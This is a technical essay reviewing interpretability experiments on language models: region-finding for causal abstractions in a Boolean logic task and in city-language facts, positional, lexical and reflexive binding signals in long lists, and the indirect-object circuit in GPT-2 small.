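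Those test inputs are new to the classifier, but they were in the graph, and the search had already used their swaps to assign them to regions. High accuracy is evidence that the regions follow some regular feature of the inputs. Showing that the explanation works for an input outside the graph would require classifying that input, swapping it with members of its predicted region, and checking whether the swaps pass.

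### A formula with a known answer

The logical task uses a row of six items, t₀ to t₅. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to judge whether this formula is true of the row:

$$o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The variable o₁ is true if the third and fifth items differ, o₂ is true if the first and sixth differ, and o₃ is true if the second and fourth are the same. Li and colleagues write o₄ for the part in brackets, o₁ ∧ o₂. Each prompt gives five solved examples and then the row to judge. After training, GPT-2 was right 99.7 percent of the time.

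The training data contained only rows and final answers, so GPT-2 could have learned any procedure that produces those answers. It could compute o₄ and then combine it with o₃, or it could compute (o₁ ∨ o₃) ∧ (o₂ ∨ o₃), which gives the same answer for every row without using o₄.

Li and colleagues began with a deliberately poor high-level model whose only variable is the answer, o₅. Under this model, every swap should give the source's answer. DAS with a one-coordinate subspace found a nearly perfect alignment at the end of the prompt, as expected, since GPT-2 has to produce its answer there. It also found an alignment at position 77 in layer 7, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78.

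Position 77 is probably too early in the prompt to hold the answer. If every item, comma, equals sign, label and line break is one token, each solved example takes 14 tokens, the row to be judged starts at position 70, and position 77 is the comma after its fourth item. GPT-2's activations there can't depend on the fifth or sixth item, which come later. Computing o₁ requires the fifth item and computing o₂ requires the sixth, so only o₃, of the formula's three parts, is available at that position.

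### What a site that holds only o₃ would score

We can work out what the swaps should look like if position 77 holds only o₃. Li and colleagues made o₁, o₂ and o₃ each true half the time. The three use different pairs of items, so we can reasonably treat them as independent, which makes o₄ true for a quarter of the inputs.

After a swap at the site, the network uses o₃ from the source but still computes o₄ from the base. The high-level model predicts the source's answer, which depends on both o₃ and o₄ in the source. The network and the high-level model disagree only if o₃ is false in the source and o₄ differs between the two inputs.

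| Source and base | Share of swaps | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₃ true in the source | 16/32 | true | true |
| o₃ false in the source, o₄ false in both | 9/32 | false | false |
| o₃ false in the source, o₄ true in both | 1/32 | true | true |
| o₃ false in the source, o₄ true only in the source | 3/32 | true | false |
| o₃ false in the source, o₄ true only in the base | 3/32 | false | true |

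The first three rows pass and together make up 26/32 of the swaps, so the predicted IIA is 0.8125. The measured value is about 0.78, and a slightly inaccurate subspace would be enough to explain the small difference.

A swap that does nothing would do much worse. It leaves the base's answer unchanged, so it passes only when the base and source have the same answer. The answer is true for 5/8 of the inputs, so the IIA would be (5/8)² + (3/8)², or about 0.53.

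The same supposition predicts the regions. Two inputs with the same value of o₄ always pass in both directions. Two inputs with different values of o₄ pass in both directions only if o₃ is true in both. A consistent set must therefore either have a single value of o₄ or contain only inputs with o₃ true. The largest such set contains all inputs with o₄ false, which make up 75 percent of the total. The inputs with o₃ true make up 50 percent, and those with o₄ true make up 25 percent.

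Li and colleagues found this division. Nearly all the inputs in their larger region have o₄ false, and nearly all the inputs outside it have o₄ true. Some exceptions are expected, because with 500 inputs, 375 would have o₄ false, and the greedy search could add seven of the others before the density fell below 0.98. They also report low accuracy for swaps between the regions, where the calculation above gives 0.50.

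One classifier used the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃, and the other used features from a sparse autoencoder. Both could predict the region of held-out inputs, and they mostly agreed.

### One region tests the explanation and the other does not

Li and colleagues report high accuracy in both regions, but the two results provide very different amounts of evidence. Where o₄ is false, the formula reduces to o₅ = o₃. Half of the swaps in that region should change the answer, so a swap that does nothing would score only 0.50. The high accuracy there is good evidence that the site carries o₃ and that GPT-2 uses it.

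In the region where o₄ is true, the answer is true whatever the value of o₃. Swaps within this region are therefore uninformative, and high accuracy on them is not evidence that the site represents anything.

The boundary between the regions is more useful than the accuracy inside the second one, because an inert site would also produce two regions with perfect scores. Those regions would divide the inputs by their answer, with 62.5 percent in one and 37.5 percent in the other. A division by o₄ instead groups some inputs whose answer is true with inputs whose answer is false, which is hard to explain unless swaps at the site have an effect.

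Even in the informative region, swaps can't determine whether the site holds o₃ or o₅. When o₄ is false, the two have the same value, so both hypotheses predict the same result for every swap within the region. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes the same problem and shows that the mistaken model makes a wrong prediction once the inputs are allowed to vary more. In the logical task, the inputs with o₄ true provide that variation, and swaps between them and the inputs with o₄ false show that the site doesn't hold o₅.

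### Splitting the answer into its parts

Since the regions differ in o₄, Li and colleagues concluded that o₅ should be broken into o₄ and o₃. They added o₄ to the high-level model, searched for it with DAS, and found a nearly perfect alignment at position 81 in layer 7 and a weaker one at position 78 in layer 5. They applied the method to the weaker alignment and again got two regions, with o₁ false throughout the larger one. They therefore concluded that o₄ is made up of o₁ and o₂, which completes the formula.

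The second round gives weaker evidence than the first. If o₁ is false for every input in a region, then so is o₄, and swapping o₄ should never change the answer. The main region of the second round therefore has no informative swaps.

Few swaps are informative about o₄. Changing o₄ affects the output only if o₃ is false in the base and o₄ differs between base and source, which happens in 3/16 of the swaps. A swap that does nothing would therefore have an IIA of 0.81. If the site at position 78 held only o₁, which is half of o₄, the IIA would be 0.875, about six points higher. The swap would then fail only if o₃ is false in the base, o₁ is true in the source, and o₂ differs between the two.

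The reason for the boundary at o₁ is also unclear. In the first round, the site held o₃, and the regions differed in o₄, which it lacked. By the same reasoning, regions that differ in o₁ would suggest a site that holds o₂ and lacks o₁. But position 78 should be the fifth item of the row, and o₂ depends on the sixth, which GPT-2 has not yet read. A site that holds only o₁ would pass every swap among the inputs with o₁ false. If the other region consists of the inputs with o₁ true, the site would pass only 75 percent of the swaps there, the same as an inert site. That doesn't fit well with the high accuracy that Li and colleagues report for both regions. Separate scores for informative swaps would probably resolve this.

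Li and colleagues found better evidence for o₁ when they searched for each variable directly with DAS. They located o₁ at position 78 in layer 5 and o₃ at position 77 in layer 7. Each position is either the earliest at which GPT-2 could have computed the variable or one token later.

They also conclude that GPT-2 uses o₄ and not the alternative formula. The nearly perfect alignment at position 81 supports this more directly than the regions do. Suppose GPT-2 represented only the values of o₁ ∨ o₃ and o₂ ∨ o₃. For a source with o₃ true and o₄ false, both values would be true, just as they would be if o₄ were true. A swap from that source could not transfer the correct value of o₄, so it would fail in bases with o₃ false. With an IIA near 1, such failures must be rare, even though the baseline is 0.81.

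Although Li and colleagues describe the method as recovering the high-level model from scratch, somebody had to recognise that the two regions differ in o₄. The search itself began with only the answer, but one of the classifiers received the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃ as its features, so it already had the parts of the formula. For a task whose solution nobody knows, a researcher would have to guess which properties of the inputs to compare. The sparse autoencoder's features don't require this guess, but someone has to work out what they mean.

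The method can also correct only mistakes that cause swaps to fail. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) includes a mistake that causes no failed swaps. A variable M in the low-level system takes only the values 0 and 2. The correct high-level model checks whether M is at least 2, and the incorrect one checks whether it is at least 1. They disagree only when M is 1, which no input produces, so every swap between inputs passes under both models. The interchange graph would therefore be complete, with no second region to learn from.

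### The languages of cities

The other experiment uses a language model that Li and colleagues did not train, and nobody knows in advance how it stores facts. The data come from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that try to separate different facts about the same thing. It records the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities. When a language model processes "Paris", a single vector may hold all of these facts. The experiment tests whether some part of that vector holds only the language.

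Huang and colleagues score the separation in two ways. The Cause score is the share of swaps that transfer the chosen fact. For example, if a model is completing "People in Paris speak" and the swap brings in the language from Tokyo, the model should output "Japanese". The Iso (isolation) score is the share of swaps that leave the other facts unchanged, so the same swap in a prompt about the continent of Paris should still produce "Europe". Ordinary DAS trains a subspace only to transfer the chosen fact. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which also trains it to leave the other facts unchanged.

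Their results for Llama2-7B show how hard it is to do both for language. The first two columns of scores are for cities not in the training data, and the last two are for new wordings of the prompts.

| Method | Cause, new cities | Iso, new cities | Cause, new prompts | Iso, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% | 27.7% |
| MDAS | 51.7% | 86.4% | 20.0% | 90.3% |

MDAS is much better at leaving other facts unchanged, but it transfers the language less often. With new prompts, it transfers the language in only one swap in five. Country and language were especially hard to separate for all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues compared.

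Huang and colleagues average the Cause and Iso scores. A subspace with no effect on the model would score almost perfectly on Iso and about zero on Cause, so its average would be about 50 percent. For language with new prompts, MDAS averaged 55 percent.

Li and colleagues applied MDAS to the language of cities in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 14, they swapped part of the vector at the last token of the city's name between prompts that differed only in the city. To get the subspace to transfer the language, they weighted the language examples five times as heavily as the examples for the other facts. The method worked poorly, with an IIA of only 14.3 percent on held-out data and edges between about 10 percent of the pairs in the interchange graph.

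The search nevertheless found clear regions. One consists almost entirely of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98 percent. All the other languages fell into a last region with a very low IIA. When Li and colleagues allowed fewer regions, English separated first and Spanish second. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features predicted the regions with 90 percent accuracy, although its most important features were only loosely related to the languages.

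### A collapsed subspace or an inert one

Li and colleagues interpret this as a collapse, in which MDAS isolated the language from the other facts only by losing most of the information about language. The subspace still separates a few major languages from the rest, but it is too coarse to transfer a language from one city to another.

The regions have a simpler explanation. London and Sydney are both English-speaking, so swapping the language between them should leave the answer as English. Swaps between any two cities with the same language would pass even if the subspace had no effect on the model's answer, so swaps within the English region or within the Spanish region are uninformative.

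An inert subspace would also explain the order in which the regions appeared. Its consistent sets would be the groups of cities with the same language, and the search would find the largest group first. Huang and colleagues list English first and Spanish second among the most frequent languages in their data.

The graph's low density is also consistent with an inert subspace, where two cities have an edge only if they share a language. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 percent of the cities speak English, 15 percent speak Spanish, and the rest are spread evenly over twenty other languages. Then about 10 percent of the pairs share a language. The 98 percent inside each region is roughly where the search would stop anyway, after adding a few outsiders.

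We can't use the classifier to choose between the two explanations, because the regions follow the languages in both. The classifier uses features of the model's whole vector at that token, and the model needs information about a city's language to answer the questions. Separating English-speaking cities from the others therefore doesn't show that the MDAS subspace holds this information. Even 90 percent accuracy is hard to judge without knowing the size of the regions. With an edge density of 10 percent, the English and Spanish regions together contain at most about 45 percent of the cities, so always guessing the last region would be right at least 55 percent of the time, and more often if the two regions are small.

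The difference between IIA and edge density gives some reason to think that the subspace isn't completely inert. If a swap does nothing, it passes in both directions or in neither, so the two measures should be equal. Here IIA is 14.3 percent and edge density is about 10 percent. If both figures come from the same pairs, between 8 and 9 percent of the pairs passed in only one direction, so the swap must have some effect. But the IIA figure may come from a different sample of held-out pairs, and the edge density figure is rounded.

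We can separate the two explanations by looking at the swaps that fail, such as those from a Spanish-speaking city into a prompt about an English-speaking one. Li and colleagues report that swaps between languages mostly fail, so the model seldom outputs "Spanish". If it nearly always outputs "English" instead, the swap had no effect. If it often outputs a third language or something else, the subspace does influence the answer, but its contents don't transfer properly from one city to another.

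This would only require counting the answers to the existing swaps. A further control would be to repeat the whole search with a random subspace of the same size. If that search also gave an English region and then a Spanish one, we couldn't learn anything from the regions about the subspace that MDAS found.

For now, the inert subspace seems the better explanation because it accounts for the regions, their order and the low density without assuming that the subspace holds any information about language. Under either explanation, MDAS did not find a usable representation of language at this site, and the failure might lie with MDAS instead of the model. A graph built from the swaps of *HyperDAS*, which outperformed MDAS on cities, might look quite different, although training it to isolate the country took about 2.4 times as much computation per pass through the data.

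The city experiment lacks a test that the logical task included. In the logical task, the larger region contained inputs with both answers, and half of its swaps should have changed the output. For a fact such as a city's language, a region with only one language can never provide this test. A convincing region would have to contain several languages, with swaps that change one into another.

### Tasks fixed in advance

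Li and colleagues state two main limits. The first is that the researcher must supply the task, the high-level model and a candidate alignment before using the method. They therefore describe it as a structured search over programs rather than a general solution to interpreting networks. If the alignment is bad, the regions may reflect its errors rather than the network's procedure, and this may have happened in the city experiment.

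The second limit is that most of their hypotheses have only one variable. With each added variable, a pair must pass more swaps to get an edge, so edges become rarer even when the model is correct. Suppose each swap passes 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent. Then 94 percent of the pairs would have an edge with one variable, and 83 percent with three. A search that requires a density of 0.98 could then return a small region for an explanation that is nearly right everywhere. Li and colleagues expect large regions to be hard to find for this reason and because the variables may interact.

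## Entity retrieval in lists: a positional explanation that fails in the middle

Li and colleagues also applied their method to a task for which other researchers had already worked out by hand where an explanation fails. A language model is given a prompt such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" and should answer "Ann". To answer correctly, it must keep track of which person goes with which food. Researchers call this binding. The model can't have learned in training what this Ann loves, so the information must be in its activations.

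### Retrieval by place in the list

Studies of short lists found that models retrieve the answer by its position. If pie is in the second group, for example, the answer is the person in that group. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) tested LLaMA-30b on two people and the countries they live in. They proposed that the network marks both members of a pair with the same tag, regardless of who or what they are. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, as expected if each person now goes with the other's country. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97 percent.

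"Place" here means a group's order in the list, not its token number. The network's answers hardly changed when Feng and Steinhardt altered the codes for token position so that the two people's vectors swapped positions.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one example, the base story has beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. In the source story, the right answer is the first drink, tea. Replacing the last token's vector in the base run with the one from the source run at layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B changed the answer to beer, which is the first drink in the base story but the right answer to neither. After layer 56, the same replacement gave tea, because by then the vector held the drink itself.

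*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) and *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) also found that networks retrieve entities by position, the second by locating a small subspace that mainly encodes order. Both studies used lists of seven groups, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that position alone predicted the networks' behaviour poorly on such lists.

### One swap, three answers

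Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare three high-level models of the task, each with one intermediate variable. All three answer every question correctly, so only swaps can distinguish them.

In one example, the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. The right answers are tea for the base and pie for the source.

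| Model | What its variable holds | Value in the source | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the group in question | 2 | jam, the food in the base's second group |
| Lexical | The word that the question asks about | Ann | ale, the food that goes with Ann in the base |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer word | pie | pie, which is also in the base |

If the swap has no effect, the answer is still tea. Every such swap is informative under all three models, so a swap can't pass this test by doing nothing. Passes of that kind complicated the results for Boolean logic and for the languages of cities.

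### Why a pointer to the answer is needed

A network that reads from left to right can't always use the lexical model, because each token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can record that it goes with Tim, so the network can retrieve what Tim loves by looking for the food marked "Tim". It can't retrieve who loves tea in the same way, because the vector for "Tim" can't include information about the later word "tea".

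Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the network gets around this by storing a pointer to "Tim" in the vector for "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, its vector picks up the pointer from the earlier "tea" and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Tim".

Left-to-right reading rules out the lexical model for such questions but leaves at least one alternative to the pointer. The vector for "tea" could store the name "Tim" itself, which the network could copy directly. The jam, ale and pie example can't distinguish these two possibilities, because copying the source's answer would also give "pie".

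The researchers therefore changed the source so that its answer was a word absent from the base, such as "cod". If the swapped vector held the answer itself, the network should output "cod". Gemma-2-2B didn't do so at the layer they had been testing, which fits a pointer whose target is missing from the base. It did when they swapped the vector one layer later, so the network can output an answer that isn't in the list.

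They also blocked information flow between tokens. When the answer came first in its group, they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 percent. When the answer came second, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even after they stopped the word in the question from attending to any person or object in the list. We would expect this if the lexical signal comes from the word in the question and the reflexive signal has to come from the list.

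### The ends and the middle of the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the main test on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and two did all ten tasks. In each model, the researchers swapped the last token's whole vector at the last layer before the answer appears in that vector.

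In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determines the answer when it points to the first or last group. In the middle, the positional model predicts only about 20 percent of the answers. The lexical and reflexive models account for many of the rest. The reflexive model does best when the answer comes first in its group, and the lexical model does best when the answer comes last, as the left-to-right argument suggests.

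None of the three models predicts the remaining answers, but they cluster around the group that the positional model predicts. If that is group 10, the network might answer with the person from group 9 or 11. The positional signal therefore influences more than 20 percent of the answers in the middle, although it is too imprecise to identify a single group. Feng and Steinhardt found a sign of this in the two-person experiments, where LLaMA could hardly distinguish two tags that were close together.

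The blur gets worse as the number of groups grows. Longer lists also have more tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler until they were as long as lists of 20 groups. Padding changed the results little, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

A network can still answer questions about the middle correctly because, without a swap, all three signals point to the same group. When the researchers arranged swaps so that the positional signal and one of the others pointed to the same group, the network consistently chose that group.

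### Adding up the three signals

To predict the whole pattern, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine the three models into one. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups in the base that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals pick out after a swap. In the example, these are 2, 1 and 3. Each group i then gets a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

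The first term is a bell curve centred on group i_P, so nearby groups also get some of the positional signal. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of a single group. The width of the bell curve depends on the place in a list of n groups:

$$\sigma(i_P)=\alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2+\beta\,\frac{i_P}{n}+\gamma$$

With 20 groups, there are 44 numbers to fit: one weight for position, 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, and α, β and γ. When the answer is in the middle of its group, the fitted bell curve is narrow at the start of the list, widens in the middle and narrows again towards the end.

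Each group's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose the positional term adds 2 to group 10's score and 1 to each of its neighbours', the lexical term adds 3 to group 4's, and the reflexive term adds 2 to group 16's. Group 4 then gets 36 percent, groups 10 and 16 get 13 percent each, and the other 17 groups share the rest. If all three signals pointed to group 10, its score would be 7 and its probability 98 percent.

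The data come from Gemma-2-2B on the musicians task. For each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, the researchers ran 150 swaps and averaged the network's probabilities over the 20 groups.

### What 95 percent agreement means

The paper reports 95 percent agreement between the combined model and the network, but this isn't the share of answers that the combined model gets right. It is a Jensen-Shannon similarity (JSS), which compares two probability distributions p and q by way of their average m:

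$$\mathrm{JSS}(p,q)=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no group in common. A uniform distribution over the 20 groups scores about 0.50 on these data.

| Version of the model | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
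| All three, with position confined to one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell-shaped positional signal alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All probability on the positional group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

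Removing the positional signal lowers the score by about 0.28 wherever the answer appears in the list. Removing the lexical signal has almost no effect when the answer comes first but lowers the score by 0.19 when it comes last. The pattern is reversed for the reflexive signal. These results agree with the individual swaps and with the left-to-right argument.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare their average of 0.95 with 0.44 for what they call the prevailing view, which puts all probability on the positional group. The comparison overstates the gain from adding the lexical and reflexive signals, because JSS penalises a prediction heavily for being certain. If the network gives 20 percent to the positional group, a model that puts everything there scores 0.39, which is lower than an even spread would score. A positional signal that can blur averages 0.76 by itself, so the other two signals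 add about 0.19, which is still a large improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, they add about 0.10.

The researchers held out some combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R for testing, but the training data included every list position many times. The score therefore shows that the three signals combine in a regular way, but not that weights fitted to one task or list length would work for another.

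To test longer text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups in the boxes task. The share of answers each mechanism predicted in Gemma-2-2B stayed about the same until the text was roughly ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became more blurred. At 10,000 tokens, hardly any positional information remained about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. Since the shares change with length, the fitted weights presumably have to change too.

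### An automatic search with ten groups

Li and colleagues tested whether their region-finding procedure would find the weakness in the middle without being set up to look for it. They gave Gemma-2-2B lists of ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled a certain container. They used the positional model as their high-level model. They took 512 prompts that the network answered correctly and swapped the last token's vector at layer 15 between all pairs of prompts.

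Only 24 percent of the pairs had an edge in the interchange graph. The search found a region made up mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last (groups 0, 1, 2 and 9). Questions about groups 3 to 8 mostly fell outside it.

This region is much better evidence than the single-language regions for cities. If the swap did nothing, a pair would pass only when both questions asked about the same place, so each region would contain a single place. About 10 percent of all pairs would then have an edge, as would about 25 percent of the pairs among questions about these four places.

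The researchers then described the region in two ways. A rule that uses only the four places selects inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90 percent and an edge density of 81 percent. A classifier that uses sparse autoencoder features of the network's activations selects inputs with an IIA of 98 percent and a density of 97 percent.

The region probably understates how often the positional model works, because an edge requires swaps in both directions to pass. The swap replaces the last token's whole vector, so the base contributes its list but little of its question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, overall, it matters little which group the base's question asks about. A swap from a question about the first group into one about the fifth should therefore usually pass, while the reverse swap often fails. When it does, the pair has no edge, even though the failure is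 due only to the source about the fifth group.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose questions are spread evenly over the ten groups, 90 percent of swaps from the four outer places pass regardless of the base, and the two directions fail independently. The density among the outer places should then be 0.90², or 81 percent, as reported. An overall density of 24 percent would mean that about 22 percent of swaps from the middle places pass, close to the 20 percent that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for longer lists. The positional model would then be reliable for all swaps from the outer places, which make up 40 percent of the total, and not only for the 16 percent in which both questions are about outer places.

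### Does the network encode the boundary?

Internal features describe the region better than the rule about places does. Li and colleagues argue that the network itself therefore encodes the distinction between inputs inside and outside the region, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The rule uses only which group the question asks about, whereas the classifier can use any of thousands of features, which may also reflect the names, the containers and the strength of each signal. A fairer comparison would give the rule some of this information. We would also need to know how many inputs each method selects, because leaving out doubtful cases can raise both of a classifier's scores.

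As with the probes on BERT, even a perfect classifier would show only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it. One could test whether the network uses it by changing the features that mark an input as outside the region and checking whether that input's swaps begin to pass.

The boundary may instead come from applying a cut-off to positional information that fades gradually from the ends of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained classifiers to read a group's place from the activations, and the classifiers confused middle places with one another more often as lists got longer. A search that requires 98 percent of pairs to pass would turn this gradual change into a sharp boundary, and a lower threshold would probably move the boundary inward. If this explanation is right, the network has no separate representation of the boundary, even though a classifier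 could predict it accurately.

### A mixture instead of a switch

Gur-Arieh and colleagues could have built a combined model that switches between explanations, as Pîslar and colleagues did for addition. It would use position at the ends of the list and the other two signals in the middle, but it would make no prediction when the base and source fall in different regions. The weighted sum covers all 8,000 combinations of places. It also accounts for answers from groups next to the positional one, which would get no probability from a switch between three exact models.

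Whether the model answers by position depends on the pair of inputs, and not only on each input separately. When the word that the lexical or reflexive signal points to was missing from the base, Gemma-2-2B relied on position instead, and its answers were spread around the right place. In a sum, a pointer to a missing word adds nothing. A division of the inputs into regions can't represent this dependence on the pair, because the same source would have to be in one region for some bases and in another for others.

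The evidence that the network adds the signals within a single run is less direct, because the fitted model predicts averages over 150 swaps. The average could look the same if the network used position alone in some runs and the lexical signal alone in others. Comparing the formula with the network's probabilities on individual swaps would help distinguish the two cases.

The sum is also only an approximation, because it leaves out interactions between the signals. When the lexical and positional signals point to nearby groups, the lexical one becomes stronger and the positional one weaker. When the lexical and reflexive signals point to nearby groups, the reflexive one suppresses the lexical one. Leaving out these effects probably reduces accuracy only slightly, since a model that still just adds the three signals, but replaces the bell curve with the network's measured positional scores,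 raises the average JSS to about 0.97.

The weighted model is unlikely to overfit, since only 44 numbers are fitted to 5,600 distributions (the 70 percent used for training), but the weights make the explanation harder to refute. In the original example, an answer of "jam" counts against the lexical and reflexive models. The weighted model gives some probability to jam, ale, pie and tea, so no single answer can refute it, and testing it requires comparing its predictions with the answers over many swaps. The weights also describe how strong each signal is at each place but don't explain why.

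The network's architecture seems to be part of the reason. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of swaps on 22 models. Position had the largest share of the three signals in every model that, like the nine earlier ones, encodes token positions the same way at all layers. In every model that varies the encoding between layers, the lexical or reflexive signal was largest. Position's share ranged from 65 percent in Qwen2.5-72B to 22 percent in the smallest Gemma-4 model.

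These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that differ only in architecture. Limiting half of the layers to nearby tokens didn't reduce the use of position. Also removing the position encoding from the other half cut the positional share of answers from 17.6 to 10.0 percent. The prompt may matter too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found a similar spread to neighbouring items when Gemma models tracked objects being removed from boxes, but much less when the prompt included two worked examples.

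Each of the three signals also still needs its own alignment. Swapping the last token's whole vector transfers all three at once, so these swaps don't show that each signal occupies its own part of the vector. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) offer a way to look for such parts in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They compare how the vectors that control attention vary together when two tokens match on a feature and when they don't, and report small subspaces for binding features in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. If swapping only the positional subspace moved the bell curve and left the other two peaks in place, that would be direct evidence that the three terms in the sum correspond to separate variables in the network.

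## Indirect objects in GPT-2 small: a circuit tested on other prompts

The explanations tested so far identify a variable and the part of the network that holds it. Much interpretability research makes a weaker claim, identifying only a circuit, the subset of components and connections that does a task. The best-known circuit, described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), handles prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found the circuit on one family of prompts, and other researchers later tested it on different ones.

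### What a circuit claims

Researchers test a circuit by knocking out every component outside it. They replace each of those components' outputs with a value that carries no information about the current prompt, then check whether the network still does the task.

An alignment makes further predictions. In the prompt above, the repeated name, John, comes second in the opening clause. In "When Tom and Ann went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the repeated name comes first. If a group of components encodes the position of the repeated name, swapping their output from the Tom prompt into the Mary prompt should make GPT-2 suppress the first name, "Mary", and answer "John". If the components encode the name "Tom" instead, the swap should not make GPT-2 suppress "Mary". The claim that these components belong to the circuit is compatible with either result.

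Wang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on one group of components and found that the group passes on both the place and the name, and that the place has the larger effect. Parts of their account therefore come close to an alignment, but the circuit's main score doesn't test those parts.

### The algorithm and the heads

In the example, John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 finds the answer in three steps:

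1. Find all the names in the prompt (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

The circuit consists of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Three groups of heads correspond roughly to the three steps. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and record where that name appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads act at the end of the prompt and use this record to reduce the next group's attention to "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

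Wang and colleagues knocked out a head by replacing its output with its average over prompts that have the same wording but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar and removes the information about which name is repeated. They scored the result by the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Mary" to that of "John". The full model averaged 3.56. The circuit fell short by 0.46, so it reached 87 percent of the model's score, a ratio known as its faithfulness.

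Wang and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on that figure. When they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. A circuit can therefore score well while leaving out components that the network would use under other conditions. To check for this, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two scores stayed close for random sets of heads, but a greedy search found sets for which they differed by 3.09, nearly the model's entire score.

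### Prompts that repeat both names

The stated algorithm fails when both names occur twice, as they do if the prompt also mentions, before John gives the drink, that Mary was happy. The second step then removes both names and leaves no answer.

Wang and colleagues tried similar prompts on the full model. GPT-2 ranked the subject above the indirect object in 23.4 percent of them, compared with 0.7 percent of the original prompts. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. GPT-2 is evidently sensitive to repetition, which is consistent with the algorithm, but it still ranks the right name higher in most of the prompts for which the algorithm gives no answer.

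*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) then tested the circuit itself on prompts that mention Mary two or three times. With three mentions, removing the most frequent name would leave the wrong name. The table gives logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
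| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Indirect object twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Indirect object three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit scores higher than the model it is meant to explain. When a prompt mentions Mary three times, the circuit's score is 2.6 times the model's.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockout procedure. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a path to the Duplicate Token Heads, because no other path mattered on the original prompts. The knockout removes all the other paths, including the one from the second "Mary", so the circuit never receives the information that Mary is repeated and keeps suppressing John. One of the S-Inhibition Heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but attends to John more than twice as much in the circuit. Nainani and colleagues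 call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the subject's second mention.

That label also reveals the answer. On the original prompts, anyone can find the subject by looking for the repeated name. When both names are repeated, the researcher has to know which one is the subject to decide which path to keep, so the circuit gets the right answer partly because the researcher has already worked it out.

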